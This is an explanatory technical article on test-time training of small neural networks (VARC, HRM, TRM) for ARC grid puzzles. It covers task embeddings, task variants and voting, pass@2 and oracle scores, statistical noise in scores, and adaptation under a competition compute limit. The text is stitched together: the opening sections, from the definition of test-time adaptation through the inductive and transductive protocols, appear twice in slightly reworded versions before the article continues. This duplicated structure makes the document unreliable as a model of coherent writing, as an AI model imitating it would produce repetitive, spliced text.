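# Test-time adaptation of neural networks to unseen tasks: what pre-training contributes and which parameters to update

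## What test-time adaptation is and how it is measured

Test-time adaptation prepares a neural network for a task that was absent from its training by briefly updating its parameters on a few worked examples of the task before it answers. Most researchers call this test-time training (TTT). Much of the controlled research on it uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle is a small, separate task with its own hidden rule and worked examples.

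Here is a made-up puzzle in the ARC format. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the black background.

```
          pair 1     pair 2     pair 3     new input

input     2 0 0      0 4 0      5 0 0      8 0 1
          0 0 3      0 0 0      6 0 0      0 0 4
          0 0 0      1 0 0      0 0 7      0 2 0

output    0 0 0      0 0 0      0 0 0
          0 0 0      0 0 0      5 0 0        ?
          2 0 3      1 4 0      6 0 7
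```

The solver has to work out that every coloured cell falls down its column until it reaches the floor or another cell. The first two pairs also fit a simpler rule, "move every coloured cell to the bottom row", but the third pair rules it out because the 5 comes to rest on top of the 6. The correct answer therefore has 8, 2 and 4 in the bottom row and the 1 just above the 4.

Real ARC tasks are larger. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) describes grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each task has two to four worked examples, usually called demonstration pairs, and one or two new inputs. The rules it mentions include reflection, symmetry and gravity.

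### Pre-training, fine-tuning and test-time training

A neural network computes its output from its input through a long series of arithmetic operations, whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To train the network, a program runs it on a batch of examples with known answers and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. For each cell, the ARC network of Hu and colleagues assigns a probability to each colour, and the loss for that cell is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right colour. This loss is about 0.1 if the probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%.

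The program then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives how fast, and in which direction, the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. An optimiser then adjusts each parameter by a small amount to reduce the loss. The simplest update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the set of parameters, L is the loss and η is a small step size. Each update is called an optimiser step.

Pre-training repeats these steps over a large collection of tasks. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained parameters and continues training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Test-time training is fine-tuning on only the few demonstration pairs of a single task.

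Vision ARC (VARC), a system by Hu and colleagues, shows the full cycle. Its main version has 18 million parameters and is pre-trained jointly on all 400 ARC training tasks. For each new task, the program reloads the pre-trained parameters, adds a fresh task embedding (a trainable vector that identifies the task), trains on the demonstration pairs for about 70 seconds on one GPU, and then runs the network on the new input. In one puzzle that Hu and colleagues illustrate, the network's prediction for the new input gets closer to the correct grid as it trains on the demonstration pairs alone.

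Large language models usually attempt the same puzzles through in-context learning. A program converts the grids to text and puts the demonstration pairs and the new input into one prompt, and the model continues the text. The model's weights do not change, so whatever it extracts from the examples exists only in the temporary values it computes while processing that prompt. Test-time training instead stores what the model extracts in its parameters.

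The name "test-time training" comes from work on a different problem. In 2020 Yu Sun and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers whose test images differ from their training images, for example because of blur or noise. The test images had no labels, so the method rotated each one and trained the network to predict the rotation. The classifier's task, recognising objects, stayed the same, whereas an ARC solver faces a new task each time, though it does get correct outputs for its examples. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) make the same distinction in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, noting that adaptation on ARC has to infer a new transformation, which is more than adjusting to a new kind of input.

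### The datasets

The original corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks. The training tasks contain 1,302 demonstration pairs in total, about 3.3 per task, which is very little data by machine learning standards.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark and an annual competition on it, also holds back a semi-private set of tasks to check scores. Its report *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes such a check on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network from the Singapore lab Sapient. HRM's developers had reported 41% on the public evaluation tasks, but it scored 32% on 100 semi-private tasks. The foundation never calibrated the two ARC-AGI-1 sets to equal difficulty, so scores on them are not directly comparable.

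ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with considerably harder puzzles, on which HRM scored 2%. This time the foundation matched the public and semi-private sets for difficulty. The competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), lists 120 semi-private and 120 fully private evaluation tasks. The semi-private tasks have passed through commercial AI companies' servers during testing, so they carry some risk of leakage.

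Some training sets also include data from ConceptARC or RE-ARC. ConceptARC is a separate collection of 160 tasks in the same style as ARC, which HRM's developers added to their training data. RE-ARC is a set of small programs that generate new input-output pairs for the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, following each task's rule. Hu and colleagues used it to generate 1,000 extra pairs per task, for a total of about 400,000, some 300 times what ARC itself supplies. The extra pairs give a network much more practice on each rule, but they cover the same 400 rules as the original tasks.

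That practice seems to help a lot. VARC's published 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1 depended on RE-ARC, while the best VARC result that Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck obtained without it was 40.00%. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much the generators add.

### Task variants, voting and pass@2

Three pairs are very little to train on, so the standard approach is to create many variants of the task. A task variant is made by applying the same rotation, reflection or recolouring, or a combination of them, to all the task's grids, including the new input. If the gravity puzzle is rotated a quarter-turn clockwise, the coloured cells slide left instead of falling. Swapping colours 2 and 7 leaves the rule unchanged. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck point out that a variant's rule can differ from the original without doing harm, provided a single rule still governs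 all the variant's grids. Combining the eight orientations with the 362,880 permutations of the nine non-black colours gives about 2.9 million variants of any task.

At test time, VARC uses 50 variants in addition to the original. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a 7-million-parameter network that feeds its working state back through itself many times, uses 1,000. With three demonstration pairs, each shown 100 times in every variant and in the original, VARC processes 15,300 samples for a single puzzle and TRM processes 300,300.

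The program uses the variants again when the network answers. It feeds the network every variant of the new input and reverses the transformation on each output, turning rotated grids back and restoring the original colours. It then counts how often each distinct grid occurs. Correct outputs are identical, while mistakes tend to scatter over many different grids, so the most frequent grid is a good choice of answer. Hu and colleagues take such a vote over 510 views of each input, which also vary the scale and position of the grid, and find that it takes negligible compute compared with training.

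ARC's rules allow two answers per test input, so the program submits the two grids with the most votes. Pass@2 is the share of tasks solved this way. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck count a task as solved only if every cell is right for every test input. They also report pass@1, which allows one answer, and an "oracle" score, which counts a correct grid anywhere on the candidate list.

Comparing the oracle score with pass@2 shows whether a method fails to produce the right grid or fails to select it. When Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck raised the number of test-time variants for VARC from 51 to 1,001, at their larger training budget, the oracle score rose by 1.63 to 3.88 points in every comparison, while the change in pass@2 ranged from −3.25 to +1.38 points. With more variants, the candidates included the right grid more often, but it did not reliably reach the top two.

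ARC Prize found that for HRM, too, variants matter more in training than in voting. Using fewer votes lowered the score only slightly if training had used many variants. HRM's developers used 1,000 variants per task, but ARC Prize found that 300 gave nearly the same score, and 30 came within 4% of it.

### Inductive and transductive protocols

Two systems can have the same pass@2 on the same 400 tasks but have been trained under different protocols. In an inductive protocol, which VARC uses, pre-training ends before the system is given any test task. In a transductive protocol, the training data includes the demonstration pairs of the test tasks from the start, but not the answers to the test inputs. HRM and TRM, as published, are transductive. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* also uses a transductive protocol, training a small transformer from scratch on the training and evaluation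 puzzles together in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

(ARC researchers also use this pair of words in another sense. There, "transduction" means that a network outputs the answer grid directly, and "induction" that a system first writes a program and runs it.)

ARC Prize does not regard the transductive protocol as cheating, since the network never receives the answers on which the benchmark scores it, but the protocol does change what a score means. HRM was trained on 960 tasks: the 400 evaluation tasks, the 400 training tasks and the 160 from ConceptARC. When ARC Prize retrained it on the 400 evaluation tasks alone, its score fell from 41% to 31%. HRM kept about three quarters of its performance without the other tasks, and ARC Prize concluded that it amounts to test-time training with no pre-training. I would put this a little more weakly because, as ARC Prize acknowledges,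 a single network was still trained on all 400 evaluation tasks, so training on some could improve its performance on others.

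## What test-time adaptation is and how it is measured

Test-time adaptation prepares a neural network for a task that was absent from its training. It briefly updates the network's parameters on a few worked examples of the new task before the network answers. Most researchers call this test-time training (TTT). Much of the controlled research on it uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle is a separate task with its own hidden rule and worked examples.

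Here is a made-up puzzle in the ARC format. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the black background.

```
          pair 1     pair 2     pair 3     new input

input     2 0 0      0 4 0      5 0 0      8 0 1
          0 0 3      0 0 0      6 0 0      0 0 4
          0 0 0      1 0 0      0 0 7      0 2 0

output    0 0 0      0 0 0      0 0 0
          0 0 0      0 0 0      5 0 0        ?
          2 0 3      1 4 0      6 0 7
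```

Every coloured cell falls down its column until it reaches the bottom row or another cell, and the solver has to infer this rule from the example pairs. The first two pairs also fit a simpler rule, "move every coloured cell to the bottom row". Only the third pair excludes it, because there the 5 lands on top of the 6. The correct answer therefore has 8, 2 and 4 in the bottom row and the 1 just above the 4.

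Real ARC tasks are larger. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) describes grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, with two to four worked examples per task, usually called demonstration pairs, and one or two new inputs. The rules it mentions include reflection, symmetry and gravity.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and test-time training

A neural network computes its output from its input through a long series of arithmetic operations, whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To train the network, a program runs it on a batch of examples with known answers and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. For each cell, the ARC network of Hu and colleagues assigns a probability to each colour, and the loss for that cell is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right colour. This is about 0.1 if the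 probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%.

The program then computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether the loss would rise or fall, and how fast, if each parameter increased slightly. An optimiser uses the gradient to change each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each such update is called an optimiser step, and its simplest form is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for a small step size.

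Pre-training repeats these steps over a large collection of tasks. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained parameters and continues on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Test-time training is an extreme case of fine-tuning in which the whole dataset is the handful of demonstration pairs from a single task.

Vision ARC (VARC), a system by Hu and colleagues, illustrates the full cycle of test-time adaptation. Its main version has 18 million parameters and is pre-trained jointly on all 400 ARC training tasks. For each new task, the program starts from the pre-trained parameters, adds a new task embedding (a trainable vector that identifies the task), trains on the demonstration pairs for about 70 seconds on one GPU, and then runs the network on the new input. In one puzzle shown in the paper, the predicted output for the new input gets closer to the correct grid during this training,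 even though the training uses only the demonstration pairs.

Large language models usually attempt the same puzzles through in-context learning. A program converts the grids to text and puts the demonstration pairs and the new input into one prompt, which the model continues. The model's weights don't change, so whatever it extracts from the examples exists only in the temporary values it computes while processing the prompt. Test-time training instead stores this information in the weights.

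The name "test-time training" comes from a method that Yu Sun and colleagues proposed in 2020 for image classifiers whose test images differ from their training images, for example because they are blurred or noisy. The test images had no labels, so the method created its own training signal by rotating each image and training the network to predict the rotation. The classifier's task was still to recognise objects, whereas an ARC solver faces a new task each time, although it does get correct outputs for that task's examples. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) also notes that adaptation on ARC has to infer a new transformation, not just adjust to a new kind of input.

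### The datasets

The original corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1. It has 400 public training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks. The training tasks contain 1,302 demonstration pairs in total, about 3.3 per task, which is tiny by machine learning standards.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark and an annual competition on it, also holds back a semi-private set to check scores. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports such a check on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network from the Singapore lab Sapient. HRM scored 32% on 100 semi-private tasks, compared with the 41% its developers had reported on the public evaluation tasks. The foundation did not calibrate the two ARC-AGI-1 sets to equal difficulty, so scores on them are not directly comparable.

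ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with considerably harder puzzles, on which HRM scored 2%. This time the foundation matched the public and semi-private sets for difficulty. The competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), lists 120 semi-private and 120 fully private evaluation tasks. Testing has sent the semi-private tasks through the servers of commercial AI companies, so they carry some risk of leakage.

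Researchers also train on two other resources. ConceptARC is a separate collection of 160 tasks in the same style as ARC, which HRM's developers added to their training data. RE-ARC is a set of small programs that generate new input-output pairs for the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, following each task's rule. Hu and colleagues drew 1,000 extra pairs per task from it, for a total of about 400,000, some 300 times what ARC itself supplies. These pairs give a network much more practice on the same 400 rules but add no new ones.

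That practice seems to raise scores a lot. VARC's published score of 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1 was obtained with RE-ARC in the training data, while the best VARC result that Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck obtained without it was 40.00%. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough estimate of what the generators add.

### Task variants, voting and pass@2

Three pairs are very little to train on, so the standard remedy is to create variants of the task by rotating, reflecting or recolouring all its grids in the same way, including the new input. Rotating the gravity puzzle a quarter-turn clockwise makes the coloured cells slide left instead of falling, while swapping colours 2 and 7 leaves the rule unchanged. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck point out that changing the rule does no harm, provided a single rule still governs all of the variant's grids. Combining eight orientations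 with the 362,880 ways of permuting nine colours, with black kept fixed, gives about 2.9 million variants.

At test time, VARC uses 50 variants in addition to the original. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a 7-million-parameter network that repeatedly feeds its working state back in as input, uses 1,000. If a puzzle has three demonstration pairs and each pair is shown 100 times in the original and in every variant, there are 15,300 sample presentations for VARC and 300,300 for TRM.

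The program also uses the variants when the network answers. It feeds the network every variant of the new input, then reverses the transformation on each output, turning rotated grids back and restoring the original colours. This gives many candidate answers to the same question, and the program chooses the most frequent one. That is a good guess because mistakes tend to produce many different grids, while correct answers are identical. Hu and colleagues take such a vote over 510 views of each input, which also vary the scale and position of the grid, and report that it adds negligible computation compared with training.

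ARC's rules allow two answers per test input, so the program submits the two grids with the most votes. Pass@2 is the share of tasks that a system solves within those two answers. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck count a task as solved only if every cell is right for every test input. They also report pass@1, which allows one answer, and an "oracle" score, which counts a correct grid anywhere on the candidate list.

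Comparing the oracle score with pass@2 helps distinguish failures to produce the right grid from failures to select it. When Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck raised the number of test-time variants for VARC from 51 to 1,001, at their larger test-time budget, the oracle score rose by 1.63 to 3.88 points in every comparison, while pass@2 changed by between −3.25 and +1.38 points. With more variants, the right grid was among the candidates more often, but it was not reliably ranked in the top two more often.

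ARC Prize found that HRM, too, benefits more from training on variants than from using them in the vote. Reducing the number of votes lowered the score less when HRM had trained on many variants. The developers used 1,000 variants per task, but 300 gave nearly the full score, and 30 came within 4% of it.

### Inductive and transductive protocols

Two systems can report the same pass@2 on the same 400 tasks after training under different protocols. In an inductive protocol, such as VARC's, pre-training ends before the system is given any test task. In a transductive protocol, the training data include the demonstration pairs of the test tasks from the start, and only the answers to the test inputs are hidden. HRM and TRM, in their original form, are transductive. So is the small transformer in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, which Vakde trained from scratch on training and evaluation puzzles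 together, in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

(ARC researchers also use this pair of words in another sense. There, "transduction" means that a network outputs the answer grid directly, and "induction" that a system first writes a program and runs it.)

ARC Prize does not regard the transductive protocol as leakage, since the network never receives the answers on which the benchmark scores it, but the protocol does change what a score means. HRM was trained on 960 tasks, made up of the 400 evaluation tasks, the 400 training tasks and 160 tasks from ConceptARC. When ARC Prize retrained HRM on the 400 evaluation tasks alone, its score fell from 41% to 31%, so it kept about three quarters of its performance without the other tasks. ARC Prize concluded that HRM amounts to test-time training with no pre-training. That is slightly too strong because, as ARC Prize acknowledges,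 the 400 evaluation tasks still trained one shared network and could help one another.

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran TRM inductively, adapting it to each test task separately. Their best score was 37.50%, compared with the 44.6% published for the original transductive version. Differences in training data and budget may account for some of the gap. The inductive protocol is still more useful for studying what pre-training contributes, because it separates pre-training from test-time adaptation.

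### How noisy the scores are

A benchmark score uses a sample of tasks to estimate the share of all such tasks that a method would solve. If that share is p and the test set holds n tasks, the standard error of the score (roughly, its typical distance from p) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For example, Ronan McGovern's small recursive network scored 6.67% in the 2025 ARC Prize competition. On 120 tasks, that is 8 solved, and the standard error is √(0.0667 × 0.9333 / 120) = 0.0228, or about 2.3 points. A 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method, which suits small proportions, runs from 3.4% to 12.6%. The result is therefore statistically indistinguishable from Vakde's 7% on ARC-AGI-2, or from the score of a method that really solves one task in ten.

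Scores on the 400 evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 vary less relative to their size, but a 40% score still has a standard error of 2.4 points. HRM scored 41% on 400 public tasks and 32% on 100 semi-private ones. The standard error of that difference is about 5.3 points, so the drop is 1.7 standard errors, which fits the foundation's view that it was on the high side of normal variation.

Comparing two methods on the same tasks is somewhat more precise than comparing them on separate samples. Both methods solve the easy tasks and neither solves the hardest, so only the tasks that exactly one method solves help to show which is better. Suppose method A solves 160 of 400 tasks and method B solves 148, a lead of 3 points. If the tasks came from two separate samples, the standard error of the lead would be 3.4 points. If the tasks are the same, and both methods solve 115 of them, A alone solves 45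 and B alone solves 33, the standard error is √(45 + 33 − 12²/400)/400, or 2.2 points. This is smaller, but still too large for a 3-point lead to establish that A is better.

Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs. The same network, trained twice from different random starting values, will solve a somewhat different set of puzzles. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran each of their configurations once, so they advise caution about small differences.

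### Where the benchmarks stand now

Frontier language models and agents built on them are close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of this year's competition, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private set, up from a winning 24.03% a year earlier, and that four teams passed 85%. The agents in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) use a 176-billion-parameter language model to write and test programs for each puzzle. They scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four modest GPUs. Small networks score far lower. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists TRM at 7.8% and HRM at 2.0%, compared with 92.5% for an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best recent score for a small network without language pre-training is 35.69%, from a 76-million-parameter model, according to Faisal.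 Small networks do better on the easier ARC-AGI-1, where a single VARC model scores 54.5% and several combined score 60.4%, which Hu and colleagues consider level with the average human. ARC Prize has moved on to testing frontier models with ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of up to 99.9%.

The small networks remain interesting because their whole training history is known. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck observe that when a language model with internet-scale training data solves a puzzle, it is hard to tell whether it worked out the rule on the spot or had been trained on similar puzzles, and retraining it without them would cost far too much. With a network of 7 or 18 million parameters, an experimenter can list every task in the training data, remove some or all of them, retrain the network and measure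 the difference.

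## How a small network is told which task to perform

HRM, TRM and VARC have quite different internals, but all take one grid and one task embedding as input. In training, each demonstration pair is a separate exercise in which the network receives the pair's input grid and its task's embedding, and has to produce the output grid. To get an answer for a new input, the program gives the network that input with the same embedding. The network never receives a task's demonstration pairs together, or alongside the new input.

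The network needs the embedding because it cannot identify the task from an input grid alone. The gravity puzzle's new input could also belong to a task that mirrors every grid, or to one that swaps two colours.

### One forward pass in each network

All three networks are transformers. In a forward pass, which is one computation from input to output, they hold a vector of 512 numbers for every position in the input and update these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector separately. The task embedding is another such vector, placed beside those of the grid so that attention can pass its contents to every cell.

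HRM's developers, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, pad each grid to 30 by 30 cells, flatten it into a row of 900 tokens and put the task embedding in front. An input layer turns the tokens into vectors, here called x. Two modules of four layers each then take turns. The low-level module f_L updates a state z_L, and the high-level module f_H updates a state z_H:

```
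repeat 2 times:
    repeat 2 times:   z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)
    z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H)
```

An output layer converts z_H into a probability for each colour in each cell. The program then repeats the pass, starting from the states the last pass produced, for up to 16 passes in total. Over 16 passes, the grid goes through 16 × 6 × 4 = 384 layers of computation, although only eight layers have parameters of their own. During training, every pass ends with an optimiser step, and a small extra output can end the series before the 16th pass. At test time, all 16 passes run.

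TRM is a simplification of HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, treats z_H as the current draft of the answer, y, and z_L as working notes, z. A single two-layer network updates both:

```
repeat 3 times:
    repeat 6 times:   z ← net(x + y + z)
    y ← net(y + z)
```

The same network can update both the notes and the draft answer because x is an input only when it updates the notes. The task embedding is part of x, so it enters every update of the notes but affects the draft answer only through them. One pass applies 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers, and 16 passes apply 672.

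VARC enlarges the grid by a whole-number factor, places it at a random position on a canvas of 64 by 64 pixels and cuts the canvas into 1,024 patches of 2 by 2 pixels. The patches and the task embedding go through ten layers once, without looping, to produce colour probabilities for every pixel. Several pixels can cover one cell of the original grid, so VARC averages their probabilities. The answer can differ in size from the input, so the network marks the answer's right and bottom edges with a special border colour.

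| | HRM | TRM | VARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, without task embeddings | 27M | 7M | 18M |
| Layers with their own parameters | 4 + 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Layers applied per answer, at most | 384 | 672 | 10 |
| Tokens per grid | 900 | 900 | 1,024 |
| Length of a task embedding | 512 | 512 | 512 |

Repeated passes seem to matter more in training than in answering. ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and came within about 5 points of HRM's score, but raising the number of passes from one to eight doubled the score. Most of that benefit remained when the network trained with many passes but answered after one. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a released TRM model, whose accuracy was 38.25% after the first recursion step and 40.50% after the fourth.

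### Why a new task requires training

The task embeddings form a table with one row for each task in the training data. A task outside that data has no row, which ARC Prize calls a major limitation of HRM. The transductive protocol avoids this by giving the test tasks rows from the start. In an inductive protocol, the program has to create a row for each new task and give it values.

VARC's program fills a new task's embedding with random numbers. TRM's code uses the average of all pre-trained embeddings, according to McGovern's *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), which also reports worse results from random values with the same mean and variance. Neither choice contains any information about the new rule, so the network can learn the rule only by training on the demonstration pairs. With the average, every new task starts from the same vector, so before that training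 the network would give the same output for the same grid whichever task it came from.

Training can store information about a task in the task's embedding or in the trunk (the parameters that all tasks share). *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev et al., 2026) describes the embedding as the only channel between a task's demonstration pairs and its test input. This description is fair for HRM and TRM as published, where one trunk serves hundreds of tasks at once and something else has to identify the current one.

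It fits VARC less well, because VARC's program adapts a separate copy of the trunk to each new task, and that copy can hold the rule by itself. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (Deliège, Beger and colleagues, 2026) found that the new embeddings often stay close to their random starting values during this training. Freezing them, either at random values or at zero, lowered the score only a little. A frozen random vector can still serve as a label, since the trunk can learn what to do when it occurs. A vector of zeros is the same for every variant, so it can't serve as a label, and the trunk must hold the rule alone. VARC therefore needs training on a new task but can largely do without a trained embedding.

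### How many parameters TRM really has

HRM and TRM give a separate embedding not just to every task but to every variant of it. McGovern works out what this means for TRM:

1,000 tasks × 1,000 variants × 512 numbers = 512 million parameters

The trunk has 7 million parameters. The embeddings have about 492 million for the 960 tasks used for ARC-AGI-1, each with 1,000 variants and the original, and about 656 million for the 1,280 tasks used for ARC-AGI-2. In both cases the trunk makes up less than 1.5% of the trained parameters.

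McGovern concludes that TRM is closer to a 500-million-parameter model than a 7-million-parameter one. Vakde calls the usual parameter counts for TRM and HRM misleading, and argues that so many embedding weights make a model more like a lookup table and make it less clear what causes its performance. Vakde would accept "7M active weights", since each forward pass uses only the trunk and one row of the embedding table.

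HRM and TRM obtained their published scores with the full embedding table, including about half a million parameters for each test task, so comparing "7M" with the size of a language model leaves out most of the trained parameters. Calling the table a "lookup table" is misleading, though, if that suggests stored answers. The training data never include the answer to a test input, so the embedding and the trunk together have to produce a grid that was not in the data.

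The objection is also much weaker when a pre-trained TRM adapts to a new task. The old embeddings belong to old tasks, and the program uses only their average. It creates 1,001 new rows for the task, or 512,512 parameters, about 7% as many as the trunk has. Nearly everything that carries over from pre-training is therefore in the trunk's 7 million parameters. The objection barely applies to VARC, because its pre-training uses no variants and its 400 embeddings contain only 204,800 numbers.

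### What happens without the right embedding

Roye-Azar and colleagues tested how much TRM depends on its embeddings. They took the model that ARC Prize had used to verify TRM's score and ran it on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with the usual 1,000 variants and majority vote. With the correct task identifiers, it solved 40.00% of the tasks with its first answer. The score fell to 0% when they replaced every identifier with a single "blank" one, whose embedding belonged to none of the evaluation tasks, and also when they gave each task a random wrong identifier.

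They suggest that the model may work like a "neural hash map", a store that returns an item when given its key. The embedding would retrieve a small task-specific program, and the trunk would execute it. The test with random identifiers cannot confirm this hypothesis, because even a network that executed every rule perfectly would fail it by executing the wrong rule. The result does show that this trunk cannot work out the task from the input grid alone.

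Roye-Azar and colleagues also say that the evaluation identifiers do not overlap with the training identifiers. This can only refer to the benchmark's official split into training and evaluation tasks, because TRM's transductive training had already covered the evaluation identifiers. The 40% score would be very hard to explain if the embeddings of those identifiers had been untrained.

Removing the embeddings before training lowers the score less than removing them afterwards. A small transformer that Vakde trained without them scored 24%, compared with 44% with them. This is probably because ARC tasks often look different from one another, so a network trained without these labels can learn to recognise some tasks by their colours and shapes. TRM's trunk had a reliable label throughout training, so it did not have to learn this.

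### Whether related tasks get related embeddings

Each variant has its own row in the table, so nothing in TRM's design indicates that two variants come from the same puzzle. The gravity puzzle and a recoloured version of it could in principle share an embedding because they have the same rule, but the network has to learn that the two are related, if it does so at all.

McGovern looked for signs of it by measuring the cosine between pairs of embeddings during pre-training. The cosine of vectors a and b is a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random vectors of 512 numbers, the cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√512 ≈ 0.044.

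The cosine between variants of the same training task never rose above about 0.1. For the evaluation tasks it was higher and kept rising, and McGovern could not explain the difference. Overall, two variants of one task were about as far apart as two different tasks. The measurement is rough because most batches contained at most one variant of any task, which left nothing to compare. Cosines could also miss a relationship that involves only a few of the 512 numbers. Still, a network that had learned to treat variants as versions of one puzzle would probably show a clearer gap between variants of one task and different tasks.

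VARC's embeddings look more orderly. Hu and colleagues mapped its 400 pre-trained embeddings in two dimensions with a method that tries to keep neighbouring vectors close together. Tasks about colouring appeared near each other, as did tasks based on logical operations such as AND and OR. These are selected examples, and they compare different tasks rather than variants of one task, so they do not directly contradict McGovern's result.

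The amount of training per embedding may also explain some of the contrast. According to Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's figures for the original systems, each VARC embedding is trained on about 100,000 sample presentations during pre-training (1,000 pairs, 100 times each), while each TRM embedding is trained on only about 330 because the presentations are spread over 1,001 versions of each task. TRM's developer partly compensates by giving the embeddings a learning rate 100 times that of the trunk.

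McGovern also tried to build the relationship between variants into the network. All variants of a task shared one embedding, and further embeddings specified which of the eight orientations and which recolouring applied. This cut the task embeddings for 1,000 tasks from 512 million parameters to 512,000, and it should have let the network learn each rule once instead of once per variant. But these models performed worse than those with a separate embedding for every variant. McGovern wonders whether separate embeddings force the network to generalise in some useful way, but sees little sign of this in the cosines.

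The failure may be specific to TRM or to this way of encoding the variants. Vakde's transformer uses one embedding per task plus a shared embedding for the orientation, and it matches TRM's score on ARC-AGI-1. Adding the orientation embedding improved the score only very slightly.

### Networks that read the demonstration pairs

A network does not need task embeddings if it receives the demonstration pairs as part of its input, as language models do in in-context learning. It can then attempt a new puzzle without an optimiser step. Shakhvalieva and colleagues tested the 27-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.6-27B without fine-tuning. It scored 36.25% pass@2 on ARC-AGI-1, though some of that score may come from earlier exposure to the public puzzles.

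HRM's developers compared the two approaches in earlier versions of their network. They told ARC Prize that supplying the pairs as input worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but that task embeddings did significantly better on ARC itself, where data are scarce. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison. A plausible explanation for the reported difference is that a network given the pairs as input has to learn a general procedure for inferring a rule from examples, and each training task provides only one rule to learn from. With task embeddings, the optimiser infers the rule separately for each task.

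Reading the pairs also takes more computation per answer. Three pairs and a new input make seven grids, or 6,300 tokens at HRM's 900 per grid. Attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons per layer grows 49-fold, from 810,000 for one grid to 39.7 million for seven.

Language models can also train on the demonstration pairs before answering. According to *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), research on ARC-like tasks has found that these temporary weight updates work better than the prompt alone. A language model already has a score before this training, which the updates can raise or lower. TRM starts a new task with an embedding that contains no information about the rule, so almost any score it reaches has to come from the updates.

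## How many optimiser steps a pre-trained start saves

How many updates a new task needs depends on the trunk the updates start from. McGovern measured the difference in 2025 by entering TRM in the ARC Prize competition, where the limit on computing time ruled out TRM's usual training from scratch.

### The compute limit

Each entry had twelve hours on four L4s, a modest data-centre GPU. TRM's recipe takes about 48 hours on four H100s, each of which can do roughly eight times as many calculations per second as an L4. The competition therefore allowed about 1/32 of the computation that TRM's recipe uses.

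That fraction is approximate because reports differ on how much compute the recipe needs. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports about three days on four H100s, while ARC Prize gives 20 to 30 hours on eight. On these figures, the competition allowed between 1/48 and 1/27 of that compute.

In practice, McGovern could fit in even less training than the estimated 1/32. The recipe takes about 750,000 optimiser steps with 768 examples per batch. The L4s could manage about 15,000 steps with 384 examples per batch, so they could process only 1/100 as many examples. Producing the answers took only about one of the twelve hours, which explains little of the shortfall. The estimate compares the GPUs' nominal speeds, and the L4s probably ran further below their nominal speeds than the H100s did.

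### Adapting to the hidden tasks

*ARC Prize 2025* lists TRM among the methods without pre-training because TRM's original recipe trains on old and new tasks together in a single run. McGovern split that run into a long first part and a short second part. The competition did not restrict what entrants did beforehand, so the first part could run on H100s, and only the second had to fit into the twelve hours.

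The pre-training data covered 1,280 public tasks: 1,000 training tasks from ARC-AGI-2, 160 tasks from ConceptARC and the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. McGovern used only the demonstration pairs from the evaluation tasks and kept the test pairs for scoring. The network matched the published TRM except that it updated its working notes four times per cycle instead of the public code's six, which McGovern had not intended. After more than 700,000 steps, the network scored 10% on the public evaluation tasks.

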